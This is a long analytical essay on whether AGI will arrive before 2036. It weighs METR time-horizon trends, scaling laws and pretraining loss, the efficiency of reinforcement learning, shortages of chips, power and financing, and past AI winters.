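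American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles they drive, so even a perfect trip across the country would be almost no evidence that a self-driving car was as safe as a human driver. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, calls this problem a "march of nines". In his experience, each step from 90% reliability to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on takes about the same amount of work. This was part of the reason for his ten-year forecast about agents, which he later abandoned.

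Coding agents became useful sooner than self-driving cars because programmers can test code and throw it away if it fails, whereas a car has to be right the first time. AI will therefore tend to take on work that can be checked or undone much earlier than work such as surgery or air traffic control. Coding agents also bring in revenue while they are still unreliable, which almost self-driving cars could not do for most of the 25 years between the minivan and the Phoenix service.

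Self-driving cars are still a good warning against assuming that the work left after an impressive demonstration will take only a year or two. AGI has to be as reliable as skilled people, and in some jobs their reliability is very high. But the 25 years of work on self-driving cars included long periods of modest funding and much weaker learning methods, so they are a poor guide to how long it will take to reach that level of reliability now.

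### Is the gap closing?

METR's November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models' designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with the newer models' rating. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

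Moving from clearly below a bar to about level with it in a year is substantial progress, and designing good tests is part of AI research. But METR has too few tasks like this to estimate a doubling time. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

In older research, METR found similar exponential growth in several fields besides software, though the time horizons differed greatly between fields. That supports the view that other fields follow coding after a delay. However, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard for the next programmer to understand.

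Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Arvind Narayanan argued that tests such as the bar exam mostly measure subject knowledge and show little about the parts of a lawyer's job that are harder to measure. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly.

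That last point is about adoption, and could be true even if AGI arrived in 2029. The gap between checkable and open-ended work bears directly on AGI, but it could keep growing while AI got better at both. If the horizon for checkable work doubles every four months and the horizon for messy work every eight, the first will grow 64-fold in two years and the second 8-fold. The ratio between them will be eight times as large, but AI that could handle one hour of messy work at the start will be able to handle eight. Predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing how fast the horizon for messy work is growing, and the size of the gap is a poor substitute for that.

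The few available measurements suggest that AI is improving faster than we would expect if AGI were a long way off. GDPval scores rose quickly, and in seven months OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. But both results come from tasks that someone had already defined and assigned. Nobody has yet published comparable measurements over time for work that consists mostly of deciding what to do, and a sceptic can reasonably expect much slower progress there.

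## Is each further gain costing more than the last?

AI could be improving quickly at every kind of work and still slow down later, if each improvement costs several times as much as the one before. Companies have sustained this pace so far by multiplying their spending, which they cannot do indefinitely. A sceptic can accept everything AI has achieved by December 2026 and still expect AGI after 2036, because the remaining gains may be too expensive to come sooner.

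### What a scaling law predicts

The case for diminishing returns rests mainly on *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a body of text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

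In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, showing that loss falls as a power of compute, data and parameters. For compute, the exponent was about −0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. The next doubling cuts the loss by another 3.4% but requires adding twice as much compute as the first. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. That would take about 9 years if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, and about 15 years if it grew 2.5-fold.

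Gains from scaling become more expensive even when the scaling law holds perfectly. People who say that scaling has hit a wall usually mean instead that the law has stopped holding.

The calculation leaves out better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast they improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain each year, and a study of the prices of open models implied a threefold one. A threefold gain each year shortens the wait considerably:

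| Growth in training compute | Time to halve the loss with fixed algorithms | Time with algorithms three times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 9.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 15.1 years | 6.9 years |

Algorithms may not keep improving at this rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below the other estimates.

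Their models may have been too small to show the full gain. Each was trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and many inventions help only in much larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In that case, some of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on growing compute and would slow if compute grew more slowly. Davidson thinks this effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

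Patel and Han see another possible limit. If most of the gains come from better data, those gains could run out, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text and filtering the existing text can help only so much. Companies also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. They have no particular reason to think progress will stall.

The calculation also leaves out how much a fall in loss is worth. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists what OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss on a fixed sample of the company's data. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively in steps. Below 0.8, models became very strong at cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they solved a series of long-standing open problems.

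The 2020 exponent implies that reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute, far less than a million times. The fall looks small because the loss is an average over single tokens. The typical probability of the correct token rises only from 40% to 47%, but the probability of getting a 100-token passage exactly right becomes about three million times higher.

Loss also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable. For example, no one can be sure what name a programmer will give a variable. Nobody knows where the floor is, but if it were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss, and halving the whole loss would be impossible.

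Even so, loss is not a good guide to when AGI will arrive. A scaling law can forecast that a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but not whether that model will be able to run a company. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart. The later models had also been trained with far more reinforcement learning, so better prediction was not the only reason for their new abilities.

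### How a straight line can hide rising costs

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on many tests, measures ability more directly. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

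The trend up to June 2026 implied a score of about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The record was at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. There is no sign of a slowdown in these scores.

But scores can rise steadily even when each gain takes far more compute than the last. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 12 points. A company that increases its effective compute tenfold every year will gain 12 points a year, in a straight line, even though each year's gain takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If its effective compute then grows only 2.5-fold a year, its gains will fall to about 5 points a year. The line bends only once growth in effective compute has slowed, so the fall can't be predicted from the line beforehand.

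Whether returns look diminishing also depends on the scale. An ECI point, like an IQ point, is not a fixed amount of useful ability. In January, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 89 days, which is about 17-fold growth a year. At that rate, each additional ECI point corresponded to tasks more than a fifth longer, so progress that looks linear in ECI is exponential in time horizon. Someone who pays for AI by the amount of human work it replaces may care more about the time horizon.

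The acceleration in 2024 may have been a one-off. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under these restrictions. Companies also began using more inference compute at about the time of the acceleration, so its cause is hard to identify.

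The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both increases. If so, neither company's progress is continually accelerating, and a third doubling might require another new method.

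### How efficient is reinforcement learning?

In a series of essays in 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. During pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. During reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then get only a signal of whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that this reduces what a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because a week of work may still end in a single pass or fail.

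Ord also looked at the charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model. He judged that using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning helped about as much as using ten times as much for inference. He concluded that recent gains had come largely from letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand at first because companies did so little of it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, from $101 million to $110 million. The next tenfold increase brings the total to $200 million. The one after that brings it to $1.1 billion, more than five times as much, for the same improvement as the first.

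This arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the amount of information is a poor measure of its value. A model may learn more about mathematics from one bit that shows whether a proof works than from thousands of corrections to its choice of words. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. However, the comparison does not fully rebut Ord, because o3 also spends much longer reasoning before it answers.

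Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, the ECI score at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the best score (95% interval 35% to 75%). So even if pretraining had stopped improving, progress might have continued at about half speed. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' models.

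Growth in the ECI has not slowed in the year since Ord's essays either. That counts against the idea that gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking were almost exhausted in 2025. It does not show that those gains are still cheap, because companies' budgets have grown too.

The dispute over inference compute is easier to test. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent progress did not depend on spending that would soon become unaffordable. A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the cost of inference was doubling faster than the length of the tasks. Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood made such a comparison in 2026 and found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed near 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer.

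For example, if a programmer costs $100 an hour, AI would do a one-hour task for about $3 and a 40-hour task for about $120. The AI's cost and the programmer's both rise 40-fold. Even if half of the AI's attempts fail, most employers would still save money, because each success would cost about 6% of what the programmer would have charged, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

Ord has also argued that agents' costs are rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. Both findings can be true, because Woodruff's ratio measures the typical cost of AI's work on METR's tasks, which can be low even if getting the most out of a model, Ord's concern, is very expensive. Extra spending on a single task usually helps an agent less and less. In METR's 2024 test RE-Bench, agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but worse when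 both had 32.

High inference costs at the limit would delay the use of AGI more than its arrival, and cheaper chips and better software would probably lower those costs. Ord's argument about training matters more for timelines. Woodruff's 3% does not apply to that argument, because the figure covers only the cost of running a trained model.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most other methods only make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. Two days later, in an analysis for METR called *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a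 year after that, seven times as fast. A scaling law predicts that the decline would gradually slow if compute grew steadily and the pace of algorithmic progress did not change.

Yang reports that Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, including some that nobody yet knows how to test. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the new rate but more than three years at the old one, so the timing depends heavily on whether the new rate lasts.

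Part of the change may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The sample also comes from the company's own code, so training on more code could lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. That might explain why the early part of the curve is so flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

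Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and Anthropic's data support him. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026) that the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The last of these has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

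OpenAI may also have been catching up. Its pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz infers that nearly all its progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and then used chips it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger training runs.

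The scaling law makes this explanation plausible. If OpenAI needed 37 times as much effective compute to get from 0.91 to 0.76, and took about three and a half years, its effective compute for pretraining grew less than threefold a year. The growth rates in the table above imply growth of 7.5-fold to 13.5-fold a year. So the loss may have fallen more slowly over the whole period than one would have expected in 2023, and the recent fall may have made up only some of the difference. This estimate is very rough, because the exponent comes from different text and a floor just below 0.76 would make the latest gains much harder.

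If OpenAI was catching up, loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog, but still faster than it did before February. Under the same scaling law, if effective compute grows 7.5-fold to 13.5-fold a year, a loss of 0.76 would fall by about 0.07 to 0.09 in the next year. That is roughly half the rate since February and three to four times the rate before it.

The other possibility is that algorithms have started to improve faster, perhaps with help from AI. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to many discoveries in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027. Jiqizhixin also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Anthropic has built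 much better models with at most five times as much training compute.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every large gain needs a much larger training run. But a company also pays for the experiments that come before the final run. If it has to run hundreds of them to find each improvement, its research can become more expensive every year while its final training runs stay the same size. OpenAI's chart cannot show whether this is happening, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. A chart that also included the compute used for experiments would be better still.

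Diminishing returns alone are a weak basis for a slow timeline. If the ECI's growth slowed to 6 points a year, its rate before reasoning models, the index would still gain 60 points in ten years, more than the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. To put AGI after 2036, a sceptic has to argue that AGI is further from today's models than today's models are from GPT-4, that progress will become slower than it was before 2024, or that AGI requires something the index does not measure.

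## Could a shortage of chips, power or money stall progress?

If each gain takes several times as much compute as the last, AI can keep improving at the same pace only while companies keep multiplying their compute. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organisation that also writes about AI, expected them to hit bottlenecks by 2030, or sooner if there was a recession, a pandemic or a great-power war. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute will take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

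### Taking chips from everyone else

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

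A company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while its share of that supply is rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share will double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. From perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would rise to over $16 trillion by 2031, more than a tenth of the world's present output.

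AI has also been taking chips from other industries. Wiblin expects that by 2030 it will absorb a huge fraction of all the chips and memory made, including production that used to go into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. This shift is already well advanced in memory, which makes up 63% of the component costs of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, which means AI's share can at most roughly double. IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% this year.

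Once AI has taken as much of the world's chip production as it can, its supply of computing power will grow only as fast as manufacturers add factories and improve their chips. By Wiblin's figures, the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by about 20% a year. If each machine also produced 30% more computing power every year, roughly the rate at which AI chips have become more cost-effective, the supply of new computing power would grow by about 60% a year.

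### How much would slower growth matter?

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models. That figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one, and AGI may need something that compute cannot supply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI is three years away and would arrive at the end of 2029. If it grows 1.8-fold a year, the wait is log 1,000 / log 1.8, or about 12 years, and AGI would arrive in 2038.

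But the slowdown isn't expected until around 2030. The table shows when AGI would arrive if effective compute grew tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and then more slowly. The last column shows when it would arrive if growth slowed immediately.

| Effective compute needed | Tenfold a year throughout | Threefold a year after 2029 | 1.8-fold a year after 2029 | 1.8-fold a year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
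| 1,000 times today's | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2038 |
| 10,000 times | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 100,000 times | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 | 2046 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 2050 |

If AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it arrives before the shortage starts to matter. If growth falls to 1.8-fold a year at the end of 2029, the slowdown pushes AGI past 2036 only if AGI needs at least about 60,000 times today's effective compute. If growth falls to threefold a year instead, that threshold rises to about two million times.

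Threefold growth a year is a reasonable guess for a world in which AI can no longer take chips from other uses. It combines 1.6-fold growth in compute with Patel and Han's estimate of a 1.9-fold gain from data and algorithms, the lowest of the estimates. A more pessimistic 1.8-fold would require something like flat spending, with chips improving by 30% a year and algorithms improving only 1.4-fold because researchers had too few chips for experiments.

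### Power, buildings and text

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Another five years of tripling would bring it to about 460 gigawatts, nearly the average electricity consumption of the United States. This tripling will certainly end before 2031, although more efficient chips let computing power grow faster than electricity use.

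Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. On this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030.

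There was little sign of this slowdown in 2026. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Builders can also work faster than usual if they are willing to pay for it. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are much harder to build quickly, so their long lead times may still slow progress later.

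The supply of text is less of a problem than it seemed a few years ago. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 27 trillion words, which is about one-eighteenth of the 2024 estimate. Efficient training uses about ten times as much text for every hundredfold increase in compute, so 18 times as much text as Qwen3 used would support a training run with more than 300 times the compute. However, much of the web is low-quality text, and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029. Reinforcement learning needs less natural text because a model generates its own attempts.

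The same study estimated that the chip supply would allow a single training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the estimate is roughly 9,000 times that threshold. A shortage of chips is therefore likely to limit experiments and service to customers long before it limits the largest training run.

### A forecast of delay, one year later

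The most careful estimate of how a compute slowdown would affect AI agents comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew exponentially at steady rates. Together, these assumptions imply that

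growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute,

where *c* is a constant. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

As a check, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as the model predicts, though the line levelled off a little at the top.

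They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown moved the projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the same horizon at 80% success by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

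One of the paper's assumptions no longer holds in 2026. In its data, the time horizon doubled every seven months, but it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, so quadrupling compute each year should have doubled the time horizon about every six months. Something else must have sped up the growth, most likely reinforcement learning.

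Their dates now look too late as well. If the best models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, they need about two more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take just over seven months at the current pace, or 15 months if the pace halved tomorrow, and either way it would happen years before 2033.

The paper's main claim, that slower growth in compute would slow progress proportionally, is untested because the slowdown has not happened. It also assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by compute and not by the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, halving the growth in compute still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%. They do not account for the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips, which is quite likely according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks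 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

### Two AI winters

Money for AI has run out before. In the 1950s and 1960s, American government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation, mostly because they wanted to read Russian. They asked a committee called ALPAC to review the results. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. The agencies cut off nearly all funding, and the field took well over a decade to recover.

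Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a similar review of AI from the mathematician James Lighthill. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British funding was then limited to a few universities, including Edinburgh, and recovered only in 1983, when Japanese plans for intelligent computers alarmed the government. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut open-ended AI research in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted it to fund work with direct military uses.

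Companies led the recovery in the early 1980s. They bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. Many expert systems were also expensive to keep up to date. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan ended its project in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. AI remained unfashionable for most of the 1990s.

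Research continued through both winters. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended treatments for infections, and Systran sold translation software to the US Air Force despite the ALPAC report. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built neural networks that read handwritten cheques. In 1997, two researchers in Europe published the LSTM, a network design that later dominated language processing until the transformer replaced it. This work needed few people and ordinary computers.

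During earlier AI winters, businesses and households kept buying computers, so the machines still became far more powerful. Spending on AI now funds much of the progress in advanced chips. A new winter might therefore slow hardware progress too, and could leave researchers with machines not much better than the ones they had at the start.

### How fragile is the money?

Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October, the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, fell more than 3.5% as people worried about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports another large fall on 5 November, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Two weeks later, the index lost 10% in its worst week since 2020. On 4 December,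 NVIDIA's shares fell 7.36% while investors questioned whether sales could cover the industry's costs, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

These falls were frightening, but after several rebounds the Nasdaq was only about 12% below its October record. By comparison, it fell 78% between 2000 and 2002.

The way companies pay for AI is a better reason for concern than share prices. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the giant American cloud companies spent more cash than they brought in this year. They used to pay for data centres out of profits, but now increasingly borrow. The bank also cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could spend $5.5 trillion by 2030. The Information reports an estimate that the data centres the world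 may want by then would cost almost $7 trillion, and suggests money is becoming scarcer than chips.

Anthropic's finances show both strength and risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and a return to operating losses. Revenue grew 47% from the quarter before, down from 144%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

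Even so, the company has promised to spend far more than it earns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in commitments, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments. Anthropic could avoid some of those commitments, because $213.8 billion of them depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $682 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some payments are not due until 2045, but Anthropic probably has to keep growing for years to afford the rest.

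Lenders had bet on that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

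Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This was reasonable, but financing that relies on suppliers guaranteeing their customers' debts could collapse quickly. If a customer fails, the supplier loses sales and has to pay the customer's debts at the same time. NVIDIA, which has backed loans for its customers' data centres, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

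### Why this is not 1973 or 1987

In 1966 and 1973, the main customers for AI were government agencies paying for research whose usefulness was still in doubt. Today's AI companies have paying users, so funding could disappear in the same way only if those users stopped wanting the product. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen above 70% by May 2026, meaning that the computing needed to serve customers used up less than 30% of the revenue from them. Anthropic could keep serving them at a profit even if investors refused to pay for another round of training.

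The Lisp machine is a closer parallel for chipmakers. Its buyers still wanted to run AI programs but no longer needed special hardware. More efficient models could similarly reduce demand for AI chips. So far, however, computing has become cheaper but people have used so much more of it that total spending keeps rising, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The rent for an NVIDIA H100, a chip introduced in 2022, rose about 50% in the first half of 2026, even though an ageing chip would be expected to lose value.

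Croucher compares AI with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay cables and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up, and other companies used the networks. AI chips would also remain usable if their owners went bankrupt, and a laboratory with cash could rent them cheaply. The chips wear out much sooner than cables, though some are still in heavy use after six to eight years. Unlike the cable companies, which had laid far more fibre than anyone needed, AI companies were short of capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

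Governments might also step in. The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, and China created a fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry in 2024. These sums are far too small to replace nearly $1 trillion of private spending a year, but a government that considered AGI a military necessity would not have to replace all of it. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which is less than a twentieth of the American defence budget.

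### A crash, a pause and a winter

A market crash by itself would probably delay AGI by a few months. Share prices can halve while customers keep paying and construction crews finish projects that already have funding. For example, lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion for Anthropic's chips by summer 2027, and that money does not depend on share prices over the next few weeks. A crash becomes more serious if lenders stop making new loans, because companies then have to stop increasing their spending on chips and data centres.

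Even in such a pause, the stock of compute would keep growing. Suppose the computing power of chips sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending on chips then stays flat while computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the total stock would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. It would quadruple over the three years, whereas growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply it by 36.

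If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that three-year pause would leave effective compute about nine times lower than without it. Companies could make up the difference in about one year of tenfold growth. If algorithms improved only twofold a year during the pause, and effective compute then grew threefold a year instead of tenfold, the delay would be about three years. A sensible estimate is therefore that the pause would delay AGI by one to three years. That would put AGI on a slow timeline only if it was already due in about 2034 or later.

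In a true AI winter, companies would buy few new chips and many researchers would leave the field. Suppose this lasted eight years, with no growth in compute and algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year. Effective compute would still rise about 26-fold, which takes 1.4 years at the present rate of tenfold a year, so the delay would be about six and a half years. AGI otherwise due at the end of 2029 would arrive in mid-2036. Recovery would probably take longer, because investors who had lost fortunes would return slowly, as they did after 1987. A delay of seven to ten years is therefore a better estimate, and it would turn even a fairly early forecast into a slow timeline.

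Funding would fall that far only if the companies' customers left too. Investors might give up on AGI after a few disappointing years, but as long as people paid for the existing models, the companies would spend some of that money on making better ones.

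## Will AI that does AI research clear the remaining obstacles?

Most arguments for a slow timeline assume that people will have to find the missing ideas. AI may do a growing share of that work, as Abram Demski suggested in reply to the worry about obstacles nobody has noticed yet. If it does, the argument that AGI will arrive unless someone stops it no longer depends on human insight alone.

Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, which helps them find better training methods sooner. They then use those methods to train a better AI, which speeds up their research further. This research feedback loop could keep speeding up, or it could fade because good ideas become scarce more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

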